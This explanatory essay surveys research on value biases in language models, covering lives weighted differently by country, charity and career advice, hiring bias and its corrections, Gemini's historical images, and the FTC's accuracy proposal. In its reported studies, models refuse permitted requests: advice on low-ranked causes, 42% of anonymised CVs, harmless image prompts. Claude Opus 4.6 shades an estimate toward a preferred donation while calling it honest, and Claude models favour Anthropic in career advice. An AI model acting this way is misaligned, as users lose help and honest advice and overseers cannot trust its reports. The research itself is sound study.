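For outcomes about human life, the correlation between a model's two least similar contexts averaged 0.71. Even so, the models may have reordered many of these outcomes between contexts. A model that always ranked preventing a death above adding a year of life, but ordered the regions at random each time, would still average a correlation of about 0.75. The models differed a great deal. Qwen3's lowest correlation was 0.42, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's was 0.96, so Claude's order of these outcomes hardly changed.

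Claude was less consistent when comparing lives with other things. When writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death for six of the seven regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing the video script and for none in the other contexts.

Trhlik and colleagues calculated exchange rates by dividing one outcome's utility by another's, with "no change" set at zero. If preventing a death scores 2 in one region and 1 in another, the rate is 2. If the scores are instead 1 and 1.25 in a Reddit post, the rate falls by a factor of 2.5, to 0.8, and the order reverses. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest.

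The 2.47 can't be applied to GPT-4o's ten to one, which is a different kind of rate because it counts people. The 2.47 also covers money and animals, not just lives, and comparing the highest of five estimates with the lowest makes random variation look like a shift. In four of the five models, a tenth of the pairs shifted more than 20-fold, probably in part because dividing by a utility close to zero gives very large numbers.

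Better evidence that context matters comes from a related test, in which models compared countries on traits such as democracy, beauty and "vibes". Changing the context significantly altered Llama 3.3 70B's choices in 37% of comparisons. Rewording the question did so in 10%, and changing the randomness of the model's output did so in 5%. Mazeika and colleagues had varied the wording and added unrelated text but hadn't changed the task.

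A developer may therefore have no single preference to correct. If a model favours one country two to one in abstract questions but treats it equally in news articles, training that halves the country's weight everywhere would create a new bias in the articles. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a small model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The new questions were also choices between A and B, so the result doesn't show that the model would write a fairer news article. All the simulated members of the assembly were American, so they were not impartial judges of how American lives should count against others.

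A model can still cause harm in a particular use. Suppose an aid agency uses a model to draft appeals after floods, and its drafts for one country are consistently less urgent than those for another with the same number of deaths. People in the first country may get less help, even if the model treats both countries equally in abstract questions. The agency can check for this by swapping the countries' names in its own documents and comparing the drafts. It should do this for every format its staff use, since equal treatment in a report is weak evidence of equal treatment in a social media post.

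### Reasons to help poorer countries first

Some people would defend a model that favours poorer countries. Whether they are right depends on equal moral worth, priority to the worse off, the cost of saving a life, and how many years of life remain. A forced choice can mix up these considerations.

Equal moral worth means that a death matters as much in Nigeria as in the United States. If a model knows nothing else about two people, it should be indifferent between them, and it should save ten people over one. A model that only broke ties in Nigeria's favour would still save two Americans over one Nigerian, so its exchange rate would be below two, and tie-breaking can't explain a rate of ten to one.

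The lower cost of saving lives is probably the strongest reason to send money to poorer countries. Suppose a charity has $1 million, and saving a life costs $5,000 in a poor country and $100,000 in a rich one (the figures are invented). The charity can save 200 people in the poor country or ten in the rich one, and counting everyone equally means choosing the 200. But cost can't justify an unequal exchange rate between lives, because the forced choice fixes the number of people saved on each side and involves no budget. A model that favours the poorer country in that choice because aid usually does more good there is using a sensible rule in a case it doesn't fit.

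Counting remaining years favours a child with 60 years ahead over a 75-year-old with 12. Poorer countries tend to have younger populations, so an average patient there may have more years to lose. But of two 30-year-olds, the one in the richer country can usually expect to live longer. A rule that maximised years of life would rank the other lower because poverty and bad health care had already reduced their life expectancy.

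Of these reasons, only priority to the worse off can favour one person over another when the numbers, costs and remaining years are equal. But priority weights apply to individuals, so they would favour a homeless American over a wealthy Nigerian.

| Reason | Favours the poorer country when | Favours the richer country when |
|---|---|---|
| Lower cost per life | The same money saves more people there | Donors have already paid for the cheap treatments there |
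| Remaining years | Patients there are younger | Patients are the same age but live longer in the richer country |
| Priority to the worse off | The person there is worse off | The person there is rich and the other is poor |

None of these three reasons implies that a life in a poorer country is worth more, because each could instead favor someone in a richer country without anyone changing nationality. If a life in a poorer country were worth more, the preference would remain even between two people with the same needs, treatment costs and years left to live.

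These reasons don't justify GPT-4o's rate for Japan and the United States either. Both countries are rich, and their life expectancies differ by years, not by a factor of ten. A preference for Pakistan over the United States might reflect concern for the worse off, but the forced choices don't show that it does. A developer should therefore aim for equal treatment by default and have users supply the costs, ages and needs that matter for a decision. Some organisations also have special duties. Kenya's health ministry can put Kenyans first because it is responsible for them, and a program built for the ministry could follow that priority without treating Kenyan lives as worth more.

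### Advice about charities and careers

A chatbot that recommends a health charity in a poor country may only be counting everyone equally and looking at costs. In May 2026, *The AIs seem like EAs* asked ten versions of leading models where they would give money if they had some. All ten listed effective global health charities, and eight put them first. Five answered in the spirit of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. When asked for the morally best jobs, seven ranked work on preventing AI catastrophes first or second, counting ties.

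One person produced these results by scoring one answer per question from each version. Five days after the test, the author added that the results were more sensitive to the prompt than they had first seemed. The author's mother, who gives mainly to local and Catholic charities, had asked three free chatbots what they would do with some money. Only one based its answer on effective altruist principles, though much of the difference came from using the free versions.

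One reader told Gemini about taking a child to hospital and wanting to help other parents, and got no effective altruist advice. This reader suggested that most people who write about giving without a particular cause in mind are close to effective altruism, so the models may be repeating the most common answer to an unusual question. But when another reader asked about Jewish and Muslim charitable giving, about one paragraph in six was still effective altruist. The models probably do lean toward effective altruism, but it is unclear how often ordinary users encounter this.

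In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence that models' leanings affect their advice. They measured five models' preferences among 72 possible recipients of donations, and separately asked the models which of two recipients a user should donate to. The correlation between preferences and advice was at least 0.94 in every model. This is partly desirable, since a model that rates a charity highly ought to recommend it. More troublingly, all five models refused more often to give advice when the choice involved recipients they ranked low. Users interested in those causes would get less help and might not know why.

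A model's advice may not change how much people give. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants donated £25.80 on average after talking to a language model, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. None of the differences was statistically significant. But the experiment did not measure which causes people chose, where a model's bias would matter most.

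The case for keeping the leaning is strongest for global health. If a donor wants to save lives, and one charity can save 20 times as many as another for the same money, a chatbot that presents them as equally good leaves out the most useful fact. But some donors feel they owe more to their neighbours or their religious community, and others want to support political change whose results are hard to measure. Giving millions of people the same advice is also risky, because a mistake about one charity could misdirect a great deal of money.

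The chatbot can easily meet part of this objection by saying it assumes the donor wants to save as many lives as possible, wherever they are. A donor who would rather support a local food bank can then say so.

A model's disclosures aren't always reliable. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes. The prompt said that an estimate on one side of a threshold would lead to a donation to a good cause, and an estimate on the other side would lead to a donation to a bad one. In one run, where the good cause required an estimate of no more than 40 million, Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and worked down to 36 million. The summary of its reasoning repeatedly described the estimate as honest. The task is artificial, and the paper says that the biases it found were often small. Still, developers should test for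 leanings themselves and publish the results, instead of relying on the model to report them.

A chatbot has more reason to offer a range of views on careers than on the relative costs of two health charities. Whether preventing AI catastrophes is the best job depends on disputed forecasts, on how much weight to give future people, and on what the user is good at. The chatbot could suggest several jobs and explain which assumptions favour each, as it might for a political question. It shouldn't add weak options just to look balanced.

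Career advice also needs a more specific disclosure when a suggested employer is the chatbot's developer. Betley and colleagues tested this with a user who was considering a less interesting job at another company and wanted research on how much interesting work matters. Claude models' answers tended to favour Anthropic, their developer. Most models' answers never mentioned a possible bias, but Claude Fable 5's often pointed out the conflict of interest when the offer came from Anthropic.

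## Choosing a correction and testing for overcorrection

A correction has to suit the decision. When a chatbot recommends a job at the company that built it, it can disclose that connection so the user can discount the advice. A similar notice would do little for an applicant whom a screening program has unfairly rejected. Corrections also need testing because they can cause overcorrection, replacing a bias with one in the opposite direction or with a false answer.

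### The available corrections

| Correction | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Change the training data | The data are wrong about a group or leave it out | Other data may carry the same bias |
| Change the post-training | The bias appears in many tasks, and one standard suits them all | It also alters tasks where the old behaviour was right |
| Change the prompt or the input | The developer can't retrain the model, or the standard applies to one product | The effect varies between models |
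| Change the output | A simple rule can recognise bad outputs | The rule also catches good ones |
| Show several answers | The question has more than one correct answer | Many decisions allow only one outcome |
| Disclose the bias and let users adjust it | The users bear the consequences themselves | Users may ignore the notice |
| Don't use the system for that decision | Mistakes do serious harm and no correction passes the tests | Whoever decides instead may be worse |

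The right correction depends partly on what caused the bias. More hiring records would not have fixed Amazon's recruiting program, but training it to predict how well people did the job might have, if managers rated men and women fairly. It also depends on who is making the correction. An employer that rents a language model from another company can't retrain it and can change only the prompt, the applications it sends and what it does with the answers.

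Deleting bad examples from the training data can change more than the intended behavior. An essay in The Conversation describes a ChatGPT joke which implied that Sicilians smell. A developer could remove jokes about the smell of Sicilian food, but the essay warns that nobody can predict which other associations would change as a result. Since the jokes aren't worth keeping, it makes sense to delete them and then test widely for other changes.

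### Showing both answers or letting users choose

Google Research acknowledged in *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate* that Google Translate used to translate the Turkish for "he/she is a doctor" as "he is a doctor" and the Turkish for "he/she is a nurse" as "she is a nurse". In December 2018 Google began to show both translations, so a user who typed "o bir doktor" got "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor", as the product manager Kuczmarski explained in *Reducing gender bias in Google Translate* (2018). The system also gave both forms of single English words, such as "surgeon", when translating into French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish.

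Both translations are correct, so the only drawback for the user is a second line to read. Showing both would be an overcorrection in a passage about John's brother, where the context makes the nurse's sex clear. According to The Next Web (2020), the original method failed to show both versions for more than 40% of queries, because the two translations often differed in more than gender. Google replaced it in April 2020 and added four more language pairs.

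A page of search results can't show two complete answers as easily. In *Managing Bias in Human-Annotated Data*, Demartini, Roitero and Mizzaro (2021) propose disclosure instead. In their example, someone searches for pictures of nurses, and 870 of the first 1,000 results show women. The search engine would display those figures and offer to rebalance the results. Like Deery and Bailey, they worry that rebalancing results without telling users could hide a real disparity. The disclosure would be more useful if it also gave the real share of women among nurses, since the picture count doesn't measure that.

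User control works best when users are choosing for themselves. The essay in The Conversation describes a program for detecting abusive posts that lets users set how much bias it tolerates. Ordinary filters wrongly flag some posts in African-American English, so a community that writes that way could sensibly adjust the setting for its own discussions. In hiring, however, the user is the employer. A recruiter who adjusted such a setting would be choosing on behalf of applicants, who would be harmed by the bias but couldn't change the setting themselves.

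### Gemini's false pictures of history

In February 2024, Google added a feature to its Gemini chatbot that created pictures of people. NBC Los Angeles reported that when one user asked for a German soldier in 1943, Gemini produced a racially diverse group in German uniforms. A request for a medieval British king produced a diverse set of rulers that included a woman. Google withdrew the feature about three weeks after launching it.

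Google's explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), says that the company had tuned the system to show a range of people because someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The rule was reasonable for prompts that leave ethnicity open, such as someone walking a dog, but it was also applied to prompts that don't, such as the German army in 1943. The model had also become too cautious and refused harmless requests.

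Google in effect chose the last correction in the table and stopped using the system to generate pictures of people for six months. Axios' *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024) reports that the feature returned alongside a new image model. A Google director told Quartz that the company had also improved its test sets and had people try to make the system fail.

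Other image generators had the same weakness. In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) collected 756 records of who took part in historical events and asked two generators for pictures of the participants. Adding a request for diversity made the pictures 11.03% less accurate on average. With one such request, DALL·E 3's accuracy about which racial groups had been present fell from 64.9% to 56.4%. When a language model first looked up the facts on Wikipedia and added them to the prompt, accuracy rose to 69.5%, higher than with no request for diversity.

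Much of the apparent conflict between diversity and accuracy therefore came from missing information, which a developer can supply. The accuracy figures are rough because a program guessed the race of each face, so some of the errors may be the program's.

The same request can also have opposite effects in different systems. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025), a pilot study of five occupations, found that controlled prompts made pictures from Google's Imagen 4 and Stable Diffusion XL Turbo much more diverse but had little effect on DALL·E 3. Grok-2 Image often overcorrected and produced uniform results.

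In 2024, Google's models showed too few White people. Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, found that a newer Google model, Imagen 4 Fast, overrepresented White people more than two other generators did. They gave all three generators 150 prompts about occupations, places and surnames, made 100 pictures with each prompt and compared the results with American census data. They tested a cheap, fast version of Imagen 4 and not the Gemini chatbot, so the result doesn't show that Google reversed its correction.

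Newer versions of an image model don't reliably show less gender bias. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) examined 8,000 pictures from four versions of Stable Diffusion and found that 76.4% showed men, and that SDXL was more skewed than the older SD 1.5. A developer who corrects for the previous version's bias could correct in the wrong direction or by the wrong amount.

### How paired tests isolate the effect of a name

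Most of the evidence on overcorrection in important decisions comes from hiring. Suppose a model recommends 50% of White applicants and 45% of Black applicants for interviews. The gap might come from the names on the applications or from differences in qualifications. A paired test isolates the effect of the name by giving the model the same application twice and changing only the name.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 language models. They wrote four pairs of applications for each of 6,006 entry-level jobs advertised in the United States, or 24,024 pairs per model. One name in each pair was distinctively Black and the other distinctively White. The model had to say yes or no to giving the applicant a phone interview.

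Only the pairs with two different answers reveal anything about the gap. With GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, the White name alone got a yes in 953 pairs and the Black name alone in 443. So

gap = (953 − 443)/24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

If the names made no difference on average, the 1,396 disagreements would split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split:

χ² = (|953 − 443| − 1)²/(953 + 443) ≈ 186

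A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, so chance is not a plausible explanation for 186.

Of the 13 models released in 2024 or later, nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and the other four, including GPT-5.4-mini, showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results are not statistically significant after adjusting for the number of models tested. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, by 1.92 points. Of the 12 later models tested for gender bias, ten favoured women, by up to 5.80 points, while GPT-5.4-mini again showed no clear gap.

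Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first pushed models past neutrality and then, as methods improved, back towards it. The results for OpenAI's models fit that account, but the evidence is limited because only one of the 14 models dates from 2023 and the OpenAI models differ in more than their post-training. GPT-5.4-mini shows that a company can build a useful model with no measurable lean in this test.

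A model with a small gap can still make many arbitrary decisions. Llama 3.1 8B gave different answers in 3,643 pairs (15%), even though its gap was only 3.01 points. Most of these differences cancelled out in the average, but in each one an applicant would have lost an interview because of a name. An auditor should therefore report how often the name changes the decision as well as which group gains overall.

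### What post-training changed

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared models before and after post-training to find out where their biases come from. It tested 29 models on 177 occupations that cover nearly half of American employment. Each model made 70,800 choices between two candidates with different qualifications. The candidates often also differed in sex, race or disability, which their applications stated openly.

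Because the qualifications differed too, the researchers needed an equation to separate the effects. Slightly simplified, it is

log(odds of choosing the first candidate) = β × (difference in group) + δ × (differences in qualifications)

For women in post-trained models, β was 0.119, so these models selected women about 13% more often than otherwise identical men (e^0.119 ≈ 1.13). If a model chose between a man and a woman who were equally qualified, it would pick the woman about 53 times in 100. The models also selected Black candidates 8% more often than White ones and disabled candidates 6% less often than others.

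Wang and colleagues describe the advantage for women as worth about one extra year of education. In the same equation, a year of work experience has over four times the weight of a year of education, so the advantage is also worth less than three months of experience. Both comparisons are correct, but the second makes the bias sound much smaller.

The researchers could also form ten matched pairs, each comparing a post-trained model with a pre-trained version of the same architecture. In these pairs, post-training increased the advantage for women by 396% and for Black candidates by 413%, and it increased the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%. These large percentages start from very small effects, because the pre-trained models chose almost at random. The published coefficients imply the following:

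| | Wins in 100 equal contests, before → after | Worth in months of work experience, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Woman against man | 50.6 → 53.2 | +3.3 → +3.8 |
| Black against White candidate | 50.5 → 52.4 | +2.4 → +2.9 |
| Disabled against non-disabled candidate | 49.1 → 47.8 | −4.4 → −2.6 |

Post-training also increased the weight the models put on each qualification by 235% to 352%. Relative to the weight on experience, the advantages for women and Black candidates grew only slightly, and the penalty for disability shrank. Even so, disabled candidates lose to equally qualified rivals more often than they did before post-training. This does not justify going back to pre-trained models, because they put very little weight on qualifications.

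The comparison with human employers uses a review of 169 experiments in which researchers sent out invented applications:

| | Human employers | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | 4% more positive responses | Selected 13% more often |
| Black compared with White candidates | 32% fewer | 9% more often |
| Disabled compared with non-disabled candidates | 41% fewer | 6% less often |

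The figure for Black candidates is 9% here because it averages the models' separate results instead of pooling all their decisions. The two columns also measure different things, since the employers decided whether to reply to an application, while the models had to pick one of two people. The human figure also depends on which experiments one uses. In a large study of Fortune 500 companies that Wang and colleagues cite as an alternative, Black applicants got only about 9% fewer positive responses.

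Wang and colleagues tried to explain why disability shows the opposite pattern by examining the post-training data of Olmo 3, the only model family in their sample whose data are fully open. Among 110,295 examples meant to teach safe behaviour, 4.6% mentioned disability, compared with 5.8% for gender and 5.1% for race. The difference was wider among examples that argued for a group's equal standing, where disability appeared 34% less often than gender and 40% less often than race.

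In the model's final layer, post-training shifted the effect of the words "female" and "Black" towards selection, and the effect of disability slightly away from it. This suggests that post-training included too few examples about disability, but the researchers did not retrain a model with more of them, which would be a much better test. If this explanation is right, the remedy is to add those examples. The disability result also shows that a correction for some groups may not reach others.

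### Hired more often but offered less

A model can favour women in one decision and disadvantage them in another. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave seven models 120 real CVs, varying the names or pronouns, and asked separately how qualified each person was, whether to hire them and what to pay. Women were 14.46% more likely to be hired than men with identical CVs, yet most of the models offered women less money, with GPT-4 and Gemini as exceptions. The pay gap was under three cents in the dollar across all industries and reached 11 cents in the worst case, Mistral's offers for consulting jobs.

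Those models are old, since the paper comes from a 2024 thesis. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, though their models include GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, which are no longer current either. They made male and female versions of 2,484 CVs and had five models estimate a salary, first as an ordinary recruiter and then as a senior expert. The average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the men in all ten combinations of model and role.

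Part of that gap came from wording, because the men's versions used phrases such as "technical lead" and the women's used "people manager". Keita and colleagues then gave both versions the same description. The man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. An estimate may also be a forecast of what the market pays women, which is less objectionable than an offer unless the employer uses the forecast to set the offer.

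An employer that tested only the hiring decision could conclude that its model favored women, correct it, and leave women with fewer jobs, still at lower pay. The two biases don't cancel out, because a woman who gets a low offer gains nothing when another woman gets an interview.

The direction can also change with the job advertisement. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026), six small open models rated how well a job suited a candidate. Advertisements full of words such as "competitive" and "decisive" led to lower ratings for women than for men with the same profile. Those that called for a "seamless cultural fit" led to lower ratings for candidates who weren't White. The models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the effect may be weaker in larger ones. Even so, a company that tests a model with one style of advertisement can't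 assume the result holds for another.

### Instructions and anonymous applications

The quickest correction is to tell the model to ignore gender and race. Such prompts can make models overlook relevant differences, and they often fail to prevent bias. Keita and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Karvonen and Marks found that simple anti-bias prompts stopped working once the researchers added realistic context. The models then favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points.

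In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) had five models score 60 CVs in the standard Japanese format under male and female names. The versions with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on average on a ten-point scale. Telling the models to disregard the name and gender made no meaningful difference overall, and Llama 3.3's lean towards women grew slightly. Removing the name from the CVs eliminated nearly all of the effect.

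Removing names is therefore the better correction here, but it led GPT-4o to refuse to assess 42% of the applications. A privacy filter had replaced each name with a placeholder, which apparently set off the model's own safety filter. If an employer's software treated a refusal as a rejection, correcting a small bias would lead to two-fifths of applicants being rejected without assessment. Even without a name, a CV that mentions a women's chess club reveals the applicant's likely sex.

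### Does a reversed bias offset human discrimination?

Someone could accept all this evidence and still want to keep the model's bias in favor of Black applicants. Human employers have long discriminated against them, and a model that favors them might offset this. If the model raises their chance of an interview by 8% and a prejudiced interviewer then lowers their chance of an offer by 8%, they end up with almost the same chance of being hired as equally qualified White applicants.

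A model's lean can offset human prejudice only where both affect the same employer's decisions. If a model replaces a prejudiced human screener, the human discrimination at that stage is gone, so the lean has nothing there to offset. Wang and colleagues also note that a minority of employers account for much of the human discrimination, while the lean appears in models from every vendor they tested. An invented example with ten employers of equal size shows the consequence. The figures are the number of Black applicants who succeed for every 100 equally qualified White applicants who do.

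| | Two prejudiced employers | Eight fair employers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 60 | 100 | 92 |
| With an 8% lean | 65 | 108 | 99 |

Black and white applicants now fare almost equally on average, but none of the ten employers treats them equally. Black applicants to the prejudiced employers are still far behind, and white applicants are now at a disadvantage with the employers that had been fair.

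An overall rate can hide such differences in real data. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues studied 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The company pymetrics had screened all of them using applicants' results in online games. Overall, its programs recommended 52.5% of Black and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. American regulators usually investigate only when a group's rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's, so this ratio would pass. But when the researchers examined each position separately, 10.6% of positions fell below that threshold for Black applicants, and those positions received over a quarter of Black applicants' applications.

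Bommasani and colleagues compare this to a program that could look balanced overall while recommending only men as doctors and only women as nurses. Their data don't show whether the applicants were equally qualified, so the gaps are a reason to investigate rather than proof of unfair treatment.

The offsetting argument is weaker still for other groups. Human employers in the 169 experiments already responded slightly more often to women, so women have no disadvantage on average at that stage for a 13% lean towards them to offset. Disabled people face the largest penalty from human employers, and the models add to it. If the separate effects add up, as they roughly did in Wang and colleagues' data, a disabled White man would win about 43 of 100 contests with an equally qualified Black woman who isn't disabled.

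This pattern also suggests that nobody designed the lean as compensation, since a developer trying to make up for discrimination would probably have included the group that employers reject most often. An undeclared lean does not meet the UN conditions for a special measure. It is also unreliable, because the next version of the model may not have it. An employer that relied on GPT-4o-mini's lean towards Black names would have lost it without notice by switching to GPT-5.4-mini.

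When many employers use similar models, the same applicants may also be rejected repeatedly. In the pymetrics data, 4% of people who applied to ten positions were not recommended for any of them, a higher share than if the decisions had been independent. By contrast, Bommasani and colleagues analysed a large experiment with invented applications to 108 American companies and found that rejection by every company was about as common as expected by chance.

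Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think this worry is exaggerated. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one no matter how many programs the employers use. The first firm's second choice may be the next firm's first choice, because the top-ranked applicant has already taken a job. They add that bias may be easier to find and remove when every decision comes from one program.

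Hedden and Raghavan's argument about how many applicants are left out is sound when the number of jobs is fixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found in a simulation that more applicants missed out on every interview when all firms used the same model. This doesn't contradict their argument, because the simulation let several firms interview the same person. Who is left out still matters, and Hedden and Raghavan show that a shared program could make the exclusion of a whole group more or less likely, depending on how extreme its bias is. The biases in hiring models are mild, so they are unlikely to exclude disabled people entirely. Disabled people can instead expect a slightly worse chance at one employer after another, and applying to an employer that uses a different vendor may not help.

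Shared programs are easy to correct, which also weakens the offsetting argument. If one repair can remove a bias at hundreds of employers, there is less reason to keep it in the hope that it balances a different bias elsewhere.

### A routine for checking a correction

Before an employer tests whether removing names from applications has worked, it should decide how large a gap between men's and women's selection rates it will tolerate in either direction. If it tests only for discrimination against women, it will count a strong bias against men as a success. The four-fifths rule is too loose for this purpose, because a program that selected women 13% more often than men would easily pass.

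The test also has to be large enough. To have about an 80% chance of detecting a gap, an auditor needs roughly

number of pairs = 7.84 × d/g²

where d is the share of pairs that get two different answers and g is the size of the gap. If names change 6% of decisions, detecting a gap of one percentage point takes about 4,700 pairs, while a gap of three points takes about 520. An audit with 200 pairs that finds "no significant bias" has shown very little. It is better to report the range of gaps that the data allow and to require the whole range to fall within the limit.

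The employer should run the same pairs before and after the correction, and include groups the correction wasn't aimed at. Disability, age and combinations such as disabled women need their own tests. So does each kind of position, since results for warehouse staff and accountants can cancel out when combined. With anonymous applications, the auditor should vary the clues that remain, such as clubs, languages and gaps in employment.

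A correction that equalizes scores is no use if it makes the program worse at its job, so some test pairs should contain one clearly stronger candidate, to check that the program still chooses that person. Other pairs should include group differences that matter, because a filter that removes every mention of disability might also delete a request for a sign-language interpreter at the interview. The auditor should count refusals and false statements as failures. When testing an image generator, the auditor should mix prompts that leave ethnicity open with historical prompts that don't, which would have exposed Gemini's error before its launch.

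The last tests should use the real task, with the employer's own advertisements, CV format and software, and follow applicants through to the salary offer. They should also include the recruiters. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite an experiment in which 528 people screened CVs with the help of a biased AI and followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time, so a human reviewer may correct much less than the employer assumes. The employer has to repeat the tests whenever the vendor updates the model, because a correction that was the right size for the old version may be too large for the new one.

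## Corrections that conflict with accuracy or political neutrality

An employer can test a correction thoroughly and still be accused of dishonesty for using it. If a vendor raises women's scores in its hiring program without telling employers, and they believe the scores are unadjusted predictions, the vendor may have misled them. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, proposed to treat undisclosed changes of this kind as deception. Whether the FTC is right depends on what the output was supposed to be accurate about, which is much harder to settle for a hiring score than for a statement about history.

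### The FTC's argument

American law bans deceptive business practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act. A practice counts as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the consumer's decisions. The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would apply this ban to the aims that companies build into their models. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, a law firm's summary, describes the reasoning, which has five steps:

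1. AI companies market their systems as tools that give the best answers they can within technical limits.
2. Users therefore reasonably expect accurate answers, unless the company tells them otherwise.
3. A company that deliberately steers answers towards another aim, without telling users, defeats that expectation.
4. Such a company is probably deceiving its users, whatever its motive.
5. Obeying a state law is one possible motive, so it is no defence.

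The FTC's example is a company that secretly trains a model to distort its answers to factual questions to correct "historical injustices". Hallucinations don't count, because they are unintended. A company may also pursue aims other than accuracy if it does so openly. But according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a sentence in the terms of service may not be enough if the company's advertising still implies that the system aims for the most accurate answer.

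The argument depends mostly on its second step, and the evidence for that step is thin. The FTC cites a finding that people accept AI answers without further checking more than 90% of the time. This is a good reason to think a distortion would do harm, since few people would catch it, but it is weaker evidence of what users believe the company is aiming for. In a passage that TechFreedom (2026) quotes, the FTC also qualifies the claim by saying that truth and accuracy are implicit objectives "in many cases", and someone who asks for a bedtime story, for example, has a different objective.

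### Colorado's two laws

The fifth step mainly targets Colorado. The FTC (2026) said that the state's AI law "appears to coerce" companies into altering outputs to advance the state's ideological objectives. The original act, passed in 2024, required companies to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in important decisions, such as hiring and lending. The FTC objected that developers had to avoid outputs with a disparate impact, meaning worse results for a protected group even if nobody intended them. This duty could apply even when the impact came from what a customer did with the output.

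Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act in April 2026. The Justice Department joined the case, arguing that the act forced developers to discriminate and so violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Unlike the FTC's objection, this one would apply even if the developer disclosed what it was doing. According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), a federal court stopped the state from enforcing the act while the case continued.

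Colorado then repealed the act and replaced it. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) dates the new law to 14 May 2026, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It contains rules on disclosure and consumer rights for automated decisions. Only the state's attorney general can enforce them, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. According to PPC Land's timeline, the court's order also covers amending legislation, so enforcement may start after the law takes effect.

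In *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026), a privacy lawyer explains that the replacement measures AI systems against existing federal and state civil rights laws. The FTC still thinks the replacement "poses many of the same concerns" because a developer could be liable for discrimination resulting from a customer's use of its product.

The FTC also suggests that federal law overrides a state law that requires deception. But Colorado treats violations of its new act as deceptive trade practices, so a company could face a state deception charge for ignoring the act, or a federal one for secretly altering its outputs to comply. Moriarty considers the FTC's argument weak because a company that complied openly would avoid both charges. Under the looser version of the argument, a state law can be invalid merely for obstructing a federal purpose, but the FTC's chairman,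 Andrew Ferguson, had previously called this "an incoherent doctrine".

Comments on the proposal closed on 31 July 2026, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted it since. Adoption would not settle the dispute, because a policy statement explains how an agency intends to enforce the law but doesn't have the force of law.

### What EPIC, the ACLU and the EFF replied

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, uses the second step to argue against the FTC. *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) argues that a reasonable consumer expects companies to obey the law, including state law, and expects not to be discriminated against. If so, a model that complies with Colorado's act is doing what users expect. EPIC cites a poll in which 75% of people supported making companies prove that their AI systems don't discriminate in decisions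 about jobs, loans and housing. But people may want such a rule because they don't trust companies to behave well without it, so the poll is weak evidence of what they expect.

EPIC argues more convincingly that discrimination can itself break the FTC Act, which bans unfair practices as well as deceptive ones. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. People applying for a flat, for example, can rarely choose which program screens them, so they can't easily avoid a biased one. The FTC applied the ban on unfair practices to the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face recognition system particularly harmed women and Black, Asian and Latino customers. Rite Aid had failed to test whether the system's matches were accurate, so in that case reducing bias and improving accuracy would have required much the same work.

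The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) distinguishes what a model says from what an organisation does with it. It argues that a developer's choices about a chatbot's answers resemble a newspaper's editorial decisions, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects. Rejecting a job applicant because of race is conduct, which governments may regulate. On this view, a ban on discriminatory hiring does not force a model to lie. The distinction is useful, but it doesn't fully answer the FTC. A vendor might comply with the ban by changing an applicant's score, which could still give an employer a false belief about the applicant.

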